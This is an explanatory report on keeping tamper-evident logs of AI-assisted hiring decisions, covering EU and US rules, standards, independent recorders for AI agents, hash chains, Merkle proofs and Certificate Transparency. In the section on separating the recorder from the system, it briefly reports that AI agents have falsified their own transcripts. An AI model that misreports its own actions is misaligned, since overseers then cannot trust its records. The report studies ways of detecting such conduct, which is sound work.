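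Following the standard will not make two companies' logs match. BSI's *AI system logging*, a proposal made while the Act was still a draft, called for machine-readable schemas to fix the format and meaning of log entries. The 2025 draft of 24970 includes an information model only as an example in an annex, and VDE says the standard imposes no fixed schema. An employer and its supplier could both follow it and still lack the shared application number needed to find missing records.

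CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the draft of prEN 18229-1, mainly addresses suppliers. A supplier must decide how much traceability its system needs by examining the hazardous situations it could create. If a harm would be irreversible, the supplier must set a retention period long enough for someone to identify the harm and attribute it, which could be much longer than six months. The draft counts interference with fundamental rights as harm even if the victim is unaware of it, so discrimination in hiring qualifies. The parties could still argue about whether a lost job is irreversible.

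The draft also treats the absence of an expected change as an event. A recruiter's missed review can therefore be logged, which would help make blank fields less ambiguous.

The standard's definition of traceability is narrower than an applicant would want. According to CEN-CENELEC, Article 12 requires logs that let an authority or the supplier verify that the system ran as the version placed on the market and within its intended purpose. A log could do this without showing whether anyone looked at the applicant's file. The definition also leaves out the operator, though a later clause covers events that help operators with their monitoring. Other headings on the contents page cover reassessing which events to log, storage and retention, and "log protection, life cycle coverage and privacy". The last heading shows that the standard addresses log protection, but not whether suppliers must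 make logs tamper-evident.

Neither standard yet provides a presumption of conformity. ISO/IEC 24970 reached its final draft in spring 2026, but its status since then is unclear from public listings. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, uses the title "ISO/IEC 24970:2026", which suggests a published edition, but still refers to the European text as a final draft. *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, from the EU-funded standards project StandICT.eu, also lists a final draft. prEN 18229-1 went to enquiry, the stage at which national bodies comment and vote, on 28 May 2026, and its catalogue entry lists 30 May 2027 as the planned publication date. If the committee meets that date, the Commission will have about six months to review the standard before the duties begin for hiring systems.

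To save time, CEN and CENELEC have adopted a temporary measure under which an AI standard with a positive enquiry result can skip the formal vote, and the committee deals with comments in the next version (*Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). If the committee uses this route for logging, a trade union that notices a missing safeguard now may have to wait until the second edition for it to be added.

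### Controls that security auditors test

Security standards focus more on insiders. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes one of the most detailed catalogues of controls, Special Publication 800-53, now in its fifth revision. US federal agencies must use it, and private companies can adopt it. Its control on the content of audit records, AU-3, requires each record to show the type of event, when and where it occurred, its source and outcome, and who or what was involved. For the applicant's rejection, such a record would show the software, the time and recruiter 17. The organisation itself would have to add the cut-off and the reason.

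NIST's control AU-9 requires an organisation to protect its log records and logging tools from unauthorised access, modification and deletion, and to alert named staff when it detects any of these. Stronger versions add write-once media, storage on a separate system, cryptographic protection, or approval by two people before certain actions. The baseline for low-impact systems includes only the basic control. The moderate baseline also limits log management to a small group of administrators, and the high baseline adds separate storage and cryptography. If an employer claims to follow NIST's catalogue, an auditor therefore can't tell which of the stronger protections it uses unless it names the baseline and options it chose.

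Non-repudiation, control AU-10, appears only in the high baseline. It requires evidence that a person, or a process acting for that person, performed a particular action, so that the person cannot credibly deny it. If recruiter 17 signs her review with a private key that nobody else can use, she will find it hard to claim later that a colleague did it. The signature protects the employer against the recruiter, but it does less for the applicant, because an employer that issues and stores the keys may be able to sign in the recruiter's name.

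Separation of duties, control AC-5, divides sensitive tasks among different people. Under NIST's guidance, for example, staff who administer access rights should not also administer audit functions. In the hiring example, the manager who sets the cut-off should not be able to edit the record of cut-offs. This makes it harder for one person to cheat, but it is a weaker safeguard when the employer as a whole wants a record changed, because both people answer to the same management.

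ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security, has shorter controls on similar subjects. Its 2022 edition requires organisations to produce, store, protect and analyse logs, to synchronise clocks, to separate conflicting duties, and to protect records from loss and falsification. The companion guidance in ISO/IEC 27002 recommends, but does not require, that administrators be unable to delete logs of their own activity, and it suggests hashing and append-only files. A company can leave a control out of its certified system if it justifies the omission in its statement of applicability, so an auditor should read that document before relying on the certificate.

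ISO/IEC 42001 serves the same purpose for managing AI. Under its logging control, an organisation decides what to log and at which stages of a system's life, but it must at least keep event logs while the system is in use. The European edition, listed in the Slovenian catalogue as ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2026), covers any organisation that provides or uses AI, so both an employer and its supplier can seek certification. A certificate would show that someone had considered when to log, but an auditor would have to examine the records to find out whether they could answer an applicant's question.

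Under all three standards, an organisation largely sets its own retention periods. If it promises to keep logs for 90 days and does so, it can pass an audit even if the people affected usually complain after that.

### Rules for US broker-dealers and Californian employers

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has firmer rules for broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves. Rule 17a-3 lists the records they must make, including details of each order, and Rule 17a-4 governs how they must keep those records. Firms must keep many core trading records for six years and others, including business communications, for three. The records must be easily accessible for the first two years.

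A firm that keeps these records electronically can use storage that nobody can rewrite or erase until the retention period ends, known as WORM ("write once, read many"). Since a 2022 amendment, it can instead use a system with a complete, time-stamped audit trail. The trail must include every modification and deletion, the time, the person responsible, if any, and enough information to re-create the original.

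Suppose a recruiter changed "none; no review" to "reviewed at 14:05" after the applicant complained. If the employer had to follow the audit-trail option, the log would have to preserve both entries, along with the recruiter's identity and the time of the change. Under the AI Act's wording, the employer might have only the second entry to show.

Rule 17a-4 also requires the system to verify automatically that its storage process is complete and accurate. An executive or an outside party must agree to give regulators the records if the firm does not. These protections cannot reveal a trade that nobody entered in the system. They also create a privacy problem, because a system that can re-create every deleted record retains deleted personal data throughout the retention period.

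California regulates how long employers keep records more strictly than how they protect them from alteration. Under state Civil Rights Council regulations in force since 1 October 2025, employers must keep automated-decision data for four years, along with applications and other personnel records. The data include the system's inputs and outputs, as well as any data used to develop or customise the system for that employer. Once an applicant files a complaint, the employer must keep the relevant records until the case ends.

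An applicant generally has three years to complain to the state's Civil Rights Department, so her record should still exist when she does. She can be less sure that it is unchanged, because the regulations do not require WORM storage or an audit trail. The regulations apply to employers and similar bodies, not to software sellers as such. But a supplier that screens applicants for an employer may count as the employer's agent, and the regulations treat an agent as an employer.

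### Who must keep what

The table below sets these rules side by side.

| Rule | Who keeps the records | What | How long | Required protection | Who can obtain them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 19 | Supplier | Automatic logs under its control | As appropriate; at least six months | No tamper-evidence | Competent authority, on a reasoned request |
| AI Act, Article 26(6) | Operator | Automatic logs under its control | As appropriate; at least six months | No tamper-evidence | Market surveillance authority |
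| AI Act, Article 18 | Supplier | Technical and quality documentation | Ten years after the system goes on the market | None specified | National authorities |
| NIST 800-53 | Organisation that adopts it | Events it selects | Period it sets | Controls against unauthorised change; cryptography in the high baseline | People it authorises |
| ISO/IEC 27001 and 42001 | Organisation that adopts them | Events it selects | Period it sets | Protection under 27001; method left open | People it authorises, including certification auditors |
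| Rule 17a-4 | US broker-dealer | Records that SEC rules list | Mostly three or six years | WORM storage or a complete audit trail | SEC and other securities regulators |
| California's employment rules | Employer or its agent | Applications and automated-decision data | Four years; longer after a complaint | None specified | Civil Rights Department, in an investigation |

Suppose the employer uses the same model to hire in the EU and in California. On 12 June 2026 it rejects two applicants, one in each place, who both scored 41. The employer must keep the Californian's data until at least June 2030. The AI Act does not require it to keep logs for the European, because the logging duty starts 18 months later and the model may be exempt even then. If the employer had made the same decisions in June 2028 with a newly installed model, it would have to keep the European's record only until December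 2028, unless a longer period was appropriate or another law required it.

For simplicity, the employer could keep both records for four years, but data-protection law may not allow it to store a European's application for that long without a good reason. It could instead set a period for each country that covers the usual time for bringing a claim, and suspend deletion as soon as somebody complains. It must also tell the supplier about the complaint. Otherwise the supplier may delete its scoring log after six months, and the employer will be able to show what score it received but not how the model produced it.

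None of the rules in the table requires the supplier to give its scoring log to the employer. Article 13 requires instructions that describe, where relevant, how an operator can collect, store and interpret the logs, but these are of little help if the log is on the supplier's servers. Article 26(6) does not entitle the supplier to the employer's cut-offs and overrides, which the supplier would need to show that the employer had misused the model. Article 25 requires a written agreement on information and technical access between the supplier of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its components, but not between that supplier and its customers. The employer and the supplier therefore need their contract, to which the applicant is not a party, to specify a shared application number, matching retention periods, and notice before either deletes anything.

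## Deciding who writes and who holds the log

A contract can oblige the employer and its supplier to keep matching records, but they still have to decide who writes the records and who stores them. These can be different organisations. For example, the employer's recruitment software could write each entry and immediately send it to an outside storage company. The organisation that writes an entry can falsify it from the start, and the one that stores it can later alter, lose or withhold it.

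The table below compares five arrangements in their plainest form, before anyone adds cryptography to make later changes visible.

| Arrangement | Who can falsify the log | Who can read it | Who pays | If the holder fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator keeps it | The operator and its administrators | The operator; others must ask or get an order | The operator | The only full copy may disappear |
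| Supplier keeps it | The supplier; the operator through the data it sends | The supplier; the operator if the contract allows | The operator, through the price | Every customer loses its records at once |
| Independent recorder keeps it | The recorder; anyone who feeds it false data | The recorder, unless the entries are encrypted; others the contract names | Usually the operator | The log disappears unless someone else has a copy |
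| Each participant keeps its own | Each participant, for its own side only | Each reads its own; an auditor must ask them all | Each pays for its own; the auditor pays for matching | One side is missing, but the others survive |
| Regulator runs a central store | Those who report to it; later, its administrators | Regulators | The industry through fees, or taxpayers | Supervision stops across the industry |

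Moving the log from the employer to the supplier gives the applicant little protection, because either company could become the defendant. The other three arrangements bring in a party with different interests, but each costs some money or reduces privacy.

### Separating the recorder from the system

A system's records about itself are useful telemetry that helps engineers see how it is running. If the CV reader crashes ten times a day, its log will probably show this, since nobody gains by hiding it. But the same log is weak evidence in a dispute. In *Audita*, a proposal for recording commands between AI agents and robots, Du and Chen (2026) point out that debugging logs do not establish who wrote each entry, what order the entries were written in, or whether any are missing. An agent can also write a false account of its own conduct. In 2026, investigators found that agents had falsified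 some of their own transcripts.

A separate recorder sits between the agent and the services it uses. When the agent asks the email service to send a rejection, the recorder logs the request and signs the entry with its own key. The agent cannot edit that entry or forge another, even if an attacker controls the agent.

The recorder still misses anything that doesn't pass through it, such as a phone call in which a manager tells a recruiter to reject everyone over 60. Du and Chen's guarantees therefore assume that the parties influence each other only through the recorded channel, and that nobody steals a signing key.

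An employer that administers both the agent and the recorder can change what the recorder writes, even if the two are separate software. Kühlewind and Birkholz require the recorder to be "logically distinct" from the agent but allow both to run on the same computer. They acknowledge that this makes collusion possible, and suggest either using an independent recorder or promptly registering each record in a transparency log, an append-only log that outsiders can check. Anyone relying on a separate recorder should therefore ask who has its administrator password and signing key.

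Du and Chen spread control more widely. Several copies of the recorder run at once, and the machine vendor, software provider, operator, insurer and regulator all hold the same fingerprint of each batch of messages, so none of them can rewrite a batch unnoticed. Each message also cites the earlier messages it acts on, so deleting a cited message leaves a broken citation. Du and Chen tested the design on groups of language models solving maths problems and on incidents they constructed based on public records of robot accidents, but not in a real dispute.

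### Comparing the parties' own logs

An auditor can also do without a central recorder and compare logs kept by parties who would find it hard to agree on a lie. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, note that the user who requests a task, the agent that chooses an action, the software that holds the passwords and the service that receives the request may all be distinct parties. Each can record its own side of an event. In the hiring example, with a screening agent and the shared identifier "trace-88" on every message, the comparison would work like this:

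1. The recruiter's software records her instruction to screen the applications and ask her before rejecting anyone, and sends it to the agent.
2. The agent records the instruction, sends an application to the supplier's scoring service, and records what it sent.
3. The scoring service records the file it received and the score it returned.
4. The agent asks the email service to send a rejection, and both record the request.
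5. The auditor collects the matching entries from all four logs and checks that every message appears on both sides with the same contents.

If the agent's log contains the recruiter's approval at 14:05 and her software's log does not, either the agent logged an approval she never gave or her software lost it. If the agent logged a two-page application and the scoring service logged one page, either the second page was lost between the two systems or one log is false. If the email service recorded a rejection that is missing from the agent's log, the agent's log is probably incomplete.

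A mismatch reveals a problem, but without signatures the auditor has only the parties' conflicting claims. *PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) solved this for networks of computers with different owners. The sender attaches a receipt to each message, a signed statement that commits the sender to the log entry for that message and all earlier entries in its log. The recipient logs the message and returns its own receipt, so each party holds the other's signature. An agent that claims the recruiter approved a rejection must produce the receipt from her software. If her software later deletes a genuine approval, the agent can use the receipt to prove that the approval existed.

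### What PeerReview guarantees

PeerReview also assigns several other computers to check each computer. The checkers collect the receipts that the computer has issued and demand a single log that matches all of them. They then run the logged inputs through a reference copy of its software and compare the results with the logged outputs. Any discrepancy is evidence that a third party can verify.

This exposes a computer that shows different records to different people. In an example from Haeberlen and colleagues, a server with ten units of storage grants five to one client and eight to another. Each grant looks proper to the client that received it, and the server could keep a separate log to show each client. But the checkers hold receipts for both grants, and any single log containing both would show that the server granted more storage than it had.

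The system guarantees that if a computer breaks the rules in a way that affects a correct computer, the checks will eventually expose a faulty computer or leave it under permanent suspicion. The exposed computer may be an accomplice rather than the one that started the trouble. The system also guarantees that a correct computer can always defend itself, because nobody can produce valid proof against it.

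Haeberlen and colleagues describe their system's limits, most of which also apply to hiring. The system cannot detect a false input, such as a weather station reporting a light breeze as a gale. A recruiter who clicks "reviewed" without opening the file creates the same problem. The system marks a silent computer as suspected, not exposed, because the network may be slow, and the computer can clear itself by answering. If a computer and all its checkers are faulty, its misconduct may go undetected. The system also detects only breaches of the stated rules, so an unfair cut-off applied exactly as written would pass.

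The replay check works only if the software always gives the same output for the same input. A language model on the supplier's servers may not, in which case a different score on the second run would prove nothing. The exchange of receipts would work even then.

With full detection, the number of messages grows with the square of the number of computers, which limited PeerReview to networks of hundreds of computers. Accepting a small chance of missing a fault made much larger networks practical. This overhead is a minor concern for an employer and one supplier. A receipt took up 156 bytes in the 2007 software, so four per application would come to about 62 megabytes a year.

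*FullReview* (Diarra, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues, 2014) criticises PeerReview for not dealing with selfish participants. A company might agree to check another's log and then skip the check to save money.

### The version for AI agents

Kühlewind and Birkholz use the same principle for AI agents, but they make signed evidence and transparency logs optional. Companies could adopt their architecture and still have only unsigned logs to compare. Their September 2026 draft also describes a setup where each agent keeps its own store and sends its records to the store of any agent it deals with. The supplier's agent would then hold a copy of what the employer's agent had claimed at the time. They concede that this requires more trust in each operator than an independent store would.

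The two failures they admit, a service that refuses to record and collusion across all the roles, especially matter to an applicant. If the email service keeps no record, the auditor has only the agent's account of the rejection. If every role colludes, the logs will match but be false. The employer and the supplier could come close to this on their own, because together they may control every log except the applicant's own correspondence.

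In one of the draft's examples, a user asks for a cheap flight, three companies' agents handle the request, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that nobody can cancel. Matching logs could show which agent changed the request, but not why. Kühlewind, Birkholz and a colleague have asked for an IETF working group to develop the proposal, and the IETF's *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* lists the group as forming.

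### What attestation adds

Remote attestation can provide signed evidence, usually from hardware, of which software was running when a record was made, which comparing logs does not establish. It differs from the attestations that Ojewale and colleagues describe, in which a person signs a statement. In a typical scheme, a security chip hashes the software as it loads and signs the hashes with a key that the software cannot read. A verifier checks the signature, compares the hashes with those of approved versions, and issues a result that the recorder attaches to the record.

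Attestation could show that an unmodified copy of recruitment software 6.1 wrote the rejected applicant's record. If the supplier's servers supported attestation, it could also show that they had loaded model 4.2. It could not show that the model received her whole application or that the recruiter read it, because unmodified software will still record a false input as given. It also would not reveal unrecorded decisions or records that were later deleted.

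If the employer approves the software versions, it can approve one that leaves out overrides, and every record from that version will pass the check. Kühlewind and Birkholz therefore recommend checking the evidence against independent reference values where one verifier might be compromised. They also use "attestation" for anything from an agent's own signature to hardware evidence, so a buyer told that records are "attested" should ask which kind the seller means. Haeberlen and colleagues designed PeerReview to work without hardware attestation, which also needs a trusted operating system and an infrastructure for certifying software and equipment.

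### The US Consolidated Audit Trail

A regulator can require every company to report to one store. The US Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) is such a store for orders and trades in the country's stock and options markets. Under an SEC rule, the exchanges and FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, built CAT, and for now they, not the government, operate it. Their regulatory staff and the SEC's use the data.

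According to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), before the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), regulators had to combine several sources, which was slow and prone to error. Some of those sources shared no key fields. An auditor faces the same difficulty when an employer and its supplier use different application numbers. The SEC proposed the CAT in 2010 and approved the plan in 2016, and the operators reported in July 2024 that it was fully in place. The plan anticipated more than 58 billion records a day, and actual volumes have been significantly higher.

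The SEC estimated in 2016 that the CAT would cost $55.8 million a year, but the first budget for 2025 exceeded $248 million. That budget works out to about $17 per million records at the anticipated volume, so the expense comes from the system's scale. Mondaq's *A Leaner CAT For 2026* reports that the operators cut the 2025 budget to $188 million, and Mondaq's *The CAT’s Ninth Life* puts the 2026 budget at about $156 million.

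Part of the saving came from keeping less evidence. Katten's *Declawing The CAT* (2025) explains that the SEC let the operators delete data after five years instead of six. In March 2026 the SEC reduced the period to three years. Mondaq's *The CAT’s New Diet* reports an estimated saving of $23.5 million to $32 million a year from the 2026 storage changes, the largest of the seven cuts approved. A regulator investigating a four-year-old trade may now have to ask the brokers for their own records, many of which they must keep for six years.

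The parties also disagreed over who should pay. In July 2025 a federal appeals court struck down the funding model, mainly because the SEC had not justified letting exchanges pass their costs to brokers. FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model* describes the replacement, which splits the cost of each transaction equally among the exchange or other self-regulatory body, the buyer's broker and the seller's broker.

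Privacy objections changed what the store contains. The SEC exempted the operators from collecting social security numbers, dates of birth and account numbers in 2020, and from collecting the names, addresses and birth years of US individuals in February 2025. In January 2026 it made these changes permanent and allowed the operators to erase any such data already stored. Regulators can still follow one customer across firms through an anonymised identifier, which some in the industry also wanted to abolish, but they must ask a broker who the customer is. SIFMA (2026), a trade association for brokers, wants a secure central system for such requests and stronger protection for the remaining data. FINRA (2026) defends the consolidated trail as essential to market oversight.

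In November 2026 the SEC proposed to take direct control of the CAT and pay for it with money from Congress. It concluded that a system with 29 owners had become difficult to administer, according to the National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in*. The industry would probably still bear the cost, because the SEC recovers its funding through fees on the exchanges, which are likely to pass them on.

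Even with a central store, regulators depend on what brokers and exchanges report. A false report goes uncorrected unless someone compares it with the report from the other side of the trade. In April 2026, the SEC asked whether to narrow the requirement that both sides report. Narrowing it would save money but remove some of these comparisons.

### Choosing for the hiring log

If a regulator kept the logs of hiring decisions, it could discover that one supplier's model was rejecting the same people at dozens of employers. But it would also hold a whole workforce's failed job applications in one place, and the CAT's history suggests that removing names would not end the dispute over linking those records. The regulator could get much of the same information by asking the few suppliers that serve many employers.

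For a single employer, the choice depends on which facts someone outside the company also records:

| Fact | Evidence outside the employer | What remains in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| What the applicant submitted | Her own copy; the supplier's copy of what it received | Little, if the copies match |
| Model version and score | Supplier's scoring log | Whether both companies misreported them |
| Cut-off of 50 | None | Whether it applied that day |
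| Recruiter's review at 14:05 | None | Whether it took place, and whether she read the file |
| Rejection | The applicant's email; the email provider's log | Little |

The employer and the supplier should each keep a log and exchange signed receipts for every application and score. The receipts protect both companies in a dispute over whether a page went missing. They don't cover the cut-off or the recruiter's review, which happen inside the employer and which the applicant is most likely to challenge. For these steps, the employer should send each log entry to an independent recorder as soon as its software writes the entry. The recorder cannot tell whether recruiter 17 read the file, but the employer can no longer add a review to the record after the applicant complains.

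The employer could send the recorder only hashes to keep applicants' details from it, but then the recorder could not replace anything the employer lost. The employer would therefore need an encrypted backup with another company, its own copy of every score, and a contractual right to the scoring log if the supplier closes or their contract ends. The employer will probably pay the recorder, which gives the recorder a reason to please the employer. Their contract should forbid deletion at the employer's request before the retention period ends, and require the recorder to give its records to a court or regulator entitled to them.

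## Making changes and omissions detectable

Cryptography reduces how much anyone has to trust the employer, or an independent recorder that the employer pays. Anyone who kept a few dozen bytes from an earlier date can use them to detect a change in the log. A rejected applicant suing the employer would sensibly assume that whoever keeps the log is completely untrustworthy. Crosby and Wallach (2009) make the same assumption in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, and require the log's keeper to prove on request that every record is still there.

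### Append-only storage and hash chains

The simplest protection is a database that accepts new records but has no command for changing or deleting old ones. This stops a recruiter with ordinary access from altering her entry after a complaint, but not an administrator who can turn the restriction off or replace the database with an edited copy. Some research systems prevent such tampering by writing each event to non-rewritable hardware before the software may continue, but this slows busy systems and requires special equipment.

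A hash chain makes edits visible without special hardware. The recorder computes a hash for each record from the record itself and the previous hash:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is record number *i*, hᵢ₋₁ is the hash before it, and ‖ joins the two end to end. H is a hash function such as SHA-256, whose output is always 32 bytes, and h₀ is a fixed starting value. Suppose an administrator changes "none; no review" to "reviewed at 14:05" in record 48,213 of 100,000. The hash of that record and all later hashes change, 51,788 in all. Anyone who recomputes the chain will find a mismatch at record 48,213. Deleting a record or swapping two of them also breaks the chain.

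Checking a record against its hash works only if everyone converts the record to the same bytes before hashing it. Two programs can store the same fields in a different order and get different hashes, which would look like tampering. Sharif therefore prescribes a standard form of JSON, a common text format for data. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a prototype log for AI agents that uses a binary format instead, because JSON does not fully specify how to write numbers and characters.

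A hash chain alone offers little protection against the person who controls it. The administrator who changed record 48,213 can recompute all 51,788 hashes in about a second, and the new chain will be valid. He can also remove records from the end, since no later record contains their hashes. When Bindschaedler and colleagues edited and deleted records at ten positions in a 10,000-record log, the chain revealed the change at nine positions but not at the last record. Sharif's format also starts a new chain for each session of an agent's work, so an employer can delete a whole session without breaking any link in the remaining chains.

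Someone outside the employer can detect a complete rewrite only if they hold a later hash from the original chain. To check even one application, they also need every record and must compute 100,000 hashes. An applicant cannot do this herself because she has no right to read the other 99,999 applications.

### Signatures and keys that change

The recorder can also sign each hash with a private key. An administrator who lacks the key can still rebuild the chain but cannot sign it, and outsiders can check the signatures without the employer's help. Nian and colleagues put signed records at the highest of their four levels of integrity. But if the employer holds the key, it can sign a rewritten log as easily as the original. Sharif's format requires the chain but not the signatures, so an unsigned log, which any administrator could rebuild, still complies.

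Someone who steals an ordinary signing key can forge old records as well as new ones. In the late 1990s, Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee, and separately Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey, worked out how to protect the old ones by changing the key constantly:

Kᵢ₊₁ = H(Kᵢ)

The recorder uses key Kᵢ to compute an authentication code for record *i*, hashes Kᵢ to get the next key, and then erases Kᵢ. A trusted party stores the first key securely and can derive all the others from it to check the log. Because the hash can't feasibly be reversed, an attacker who breaks in just before record 60,000 can forge that record and everything after it, but not the 59,999 records before it. Bellare and Yee called this property forward integrity. Schneier and Kelsey also encrypted the entries so that the attacker couldn't read the old ones.

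The hacker can still delete the most recent records and write nothing more, so the log appears to have ended early. A larger problem for the applicant is that whoever has the first key, which in most companies would be the employer, can forge everything. Later schemes let anyone check the log with a public key, so nobody has to share the secret one, but an employer could secretly keep the first private key it is supposed to erase. Crosby and Wallach say the older work assumes the log-keeper is honest until a break-in. Evolving keys therefore suit an employer worried about hackers or a resentful administrator, but do little for an applicant who distrusts the employer.

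### Merkle trees and short proofs

A Merkle tree lets the applicant check her own record without seeing anyone else's. Suppose a log has four records whose hashes are A, B, C and D. The recorder joins A and B and hashes the result to get AB. It does the same with C and D to get CD, and then with AB and CD to get a single top hash. Changing any record changes every hash above it, including the top one, as transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* shows with a diagram of a similar tree.

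An inclusion proof shows that a record is in the log. For the third record, the employer supplies only two hashes, D and AB. The applicant hashes her own record to get C, combines it with D to get CD, and combines AB with CD. If the result equals the published top hash, her record is in the log exactly as she saw it.

Each doubling of the log adds only one hash to the proof. For 100,000 records, the tree has 17 levels above the records, since 2¹⁷ is 131,072, so an inclusion proof needs at most 17 hashes, or 544 bytes at 32 bytes each. After five years and half a million applications, a proof would need at most 19 hashes, or 608 bytes. Building the tree for 100,000 records takes 199,999 hashes, about twice the 100,000 needed for a chain, but the employer does that work once, and each applicant's check then takes very little computation. For a log of 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach estimate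 that a chain could need an 800-megabyte file to prove that one randomly chosen event was present, whereas their tree needed three kilobytes.

An auditor who kept last month's top hash can ask for a consistency proof to check whether the employer has since rewritten any of the records that hash covers. An inclusion proof does not show this. Suppose the log had four records then and has eight now. The employer supplies the combined hash of the four new records. The auditor joins it to the old top hash, hashes the pair, and checks that the result equals the new top hash. If the employer had altered, removed or reordered any of the first four records, no hash it could supply would give a match. For a log that has grown from 100,000 to 200,000 records, the proof needs at most 19 hashes.

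Crosby and Wallach stress that somebody has to ask for these proofs. If nobody will check a new record or top hash, and the employer knows this, the employer can tamper with it undetected. Crosby and Wallach also assume that at least one auditor is incorruptible. Each top hash has to be checked by at least one auditor, but not by all of them.

### Publishing the top hash

A top hash starts to protect the log when someone outside the employer receives it. Until then, the employer can change a record and rebuild the tree. The software recorded the applicant's rejection at 14:10 on 12 June. The employer has until 15:00 to invent a review if it publishes a top hash every hour, or until the end of June if it publishes once a month. Both deadlines pass well before she complains in December, but a manager who notices the missing review the next morning could still invent one under the monthly schedule.

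Publication leaves one serious attack possible, the split view, in which the employer keeps two logs. The regulator's version contains an internal warning from March about the model, which makes the employer look vigilant. The insurer's version omits it, because the policy would not cover a problem the employer already knew about. Each version has its own top hash, signatures and valid proofs, so the regulator and insurer can detect the deception only by comparing hashes. Bindschaedler and colleagues created forked logs at ten points, and neither the chain nor the tree exposed any of them. Comparing the forks with top hashes published earlier exposed all ten.

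Readers can exchange and compare top hashes, which computer scientists call gossip, but that is a lot to expect of an applicant. A witness can compare them for her. It stores the last top hash it signed and requests a consistency proof when the employer presents a new one. It countersigns only if the proof shows that the new log extends the old one. Readers then reject any top hash that lacks enough witnesses' signatures.

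Requiring more signatures makes the fraud harder. If there are five witnesses and readers require three signatures, the employer needs three for each of its two versions. Any two groups of three drawn from five share at least one member, so a single dishonest witness could be enough. If readers require four signatures, the two groups share at least three members, all of whom would have to be dishonest. However, the log then can't publish when two witnesses are offline.

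The supplier, a trade union and an audit firm could all witness the hiring log, and employers could witness one another's logs. Witnesses receive only hashes, so they learn nothing about applicants beyond roughly how many there are.

Maniatis and Baker (2002), in *Secure History Preservation through Timeline Entanglement*, propose an even simpler method for organisations that distrust one another, in which each regularly records the other's latest hash in its own log. If an employer rewrote its March records, they would no longer match a hash in the supplier's log, and the supplier would have to rewrite its own log to help hide the change. This takes almost no extra work, but it does not protect the applicant if the two companies collude.

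### Records that nobody entered

None of these methods can reveal that a record is missing if it never entered the log. *Disclosure Evidence* (2026), an individual IETF draft about access to data, states that hash chains "are silent about records that were never created". It proposes getting a second account of activity from another system, in this case the database people are reading. The draft notes that one company often runs both systems and can suppress the second account too. A file of signed records also still verifies if its last records are removed, so an auditor needs a total from another source to detect the removal.

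The employer's auditor already had one such total from the supplier's invoices, which revealed 600 missing applications. The invoices would not reveal applications that the employer discarded before scoring. If a filter in the recruitment software silently deletes every applicant over 60, the supplier never receives those applications and does not bill for them. The employer's log and the supplier's log then agree, even though both omit those applicants.

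If the software numbers each application as soon as it arrives, a later deletion leaves a gap in the sequence. If the software filters applications before numbering them, the discarded ones leave no gap, and only the applicants know about them, apart from whoever runs the software.

### Receipts for the people affected

A receipt gives an applicant something she can hold against the log. For the hiring system it could work like this:

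1. She submits her application. The recruitment software immediately replies with a signed promise to log it within an hour. The promise includes a hash of what the software received, mixed with random data so that nobody can guess the contents from it.
2. After the next top hash, the employer sends her the inclusion proof and the witnesses' signatures.
3. If the employer rejects her, the rejection email includes a second receipt for the record of that decision.

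The proof is small enough to fit in an email or a printed QR code. She should be able to check it on a website run by a regulator or a union, because the employer's own site could report an invalid proof as valid.

The signed promise in the first step lets an applicant prove that the employer broke the promise if the log has no record for her. Without it, the employer could answer her complaint by saying that her application never arrived. The second receipt fixes what the employer recorded about the decision, including any review, before the employer knows who will complain.

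Not everyone has to check. Suppose the employer drops 50 applications, and each of the 50 applicants independently has a 5% chance of checking. The chance that nobody checks is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, so the chance that at least one notices is:

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%

The protection is much weaker for small omissions. The chance of discovery falls to 40% if the employer drops ten applications and to 5% if it drops one. The protection also depends on applicants acting independently. If all 50 applied through one job centre that checks either for everybody or for nobody, the chance is only 5%. An employer that can guess who is unlikely to check will drop those people. If each of them has a 1% chance of checking, dropping 50 carries a 39% risk of discovery. Receipts therefore deter an employer from dropping whole groups better than they protect any one person. A union or regulator that checked receipts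 automatically could raise all these figures considerably.

If applicants never get receipts, they cannot detect missing records, however many the employer drops. The chain, the signatures and the witnesses' checks will all still pass. An applicant might have a confirmation email or a copy of the web form, but she would not think to use it unless she found out that her record was missing from the log.

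### Certificate Transparency

The largest working system of this kind protects websites. A browser that connects to a bank relies on a certificate from a certificate authority, a company that vouches for the site's identity. If an authority makes a mistake or is hacked, it can issue a certificate for the bank's address to a criminal without the bank finding out. Under Certificate Transparency, authorities enter the certificates they issue in public Merkle-tree logs, where the bank can look for any it did not request. IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021) says the intention is for browsers to eventually refuse certificates missing from the logs, which would force authorities to log every certificate they issue. Chrome, Safari and Firefox now refuse unlogged certificates.

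In 2015, Google discovered from the logs that staff at a Symantec company had issued a certificate for google.com without Google's permission.

The logs themselves have also failed. In 2020 hackers reached a server that held the signing key for a log run by the certificate authority DigiCert. In 2021 a single bit flipped in another DigiCert log, so its records no longer matched the top hash DigiCert had signed. The error was accidental, but an append-only log offers no way to correct it, and DigiCert had to stop adding certificates to that log. The damage was limited because operators start a new log for each year of certificates and authorities register each certificate in more than one log. An employer would do well to adopt both practices, because otherwise a faulty disk could make an honestly kept log look falsified during a lawsuit.

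Split views remain a weakness. Browsers never widely adopted gossip, partly because comparing the log data they had received could reveal which sites people visit. The original design also has logs return only a signed promise to add the certificate, usually within 24 hours, and browsers mostly accept the promise without checking that the log kept it.

Few operators adopted version 2.0 of the protocol, but a different redesign, which began in 2024 with Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority, did spread. Its newer logs publish the tree as ordinary files, which other servers can copy and pass on at low cost. The lower cost matters because few organisations had been willing to run a log. The newer logs also add each certificate before signing for it, so readers no longer have to wait for a signed-for certificate to appear in the log.

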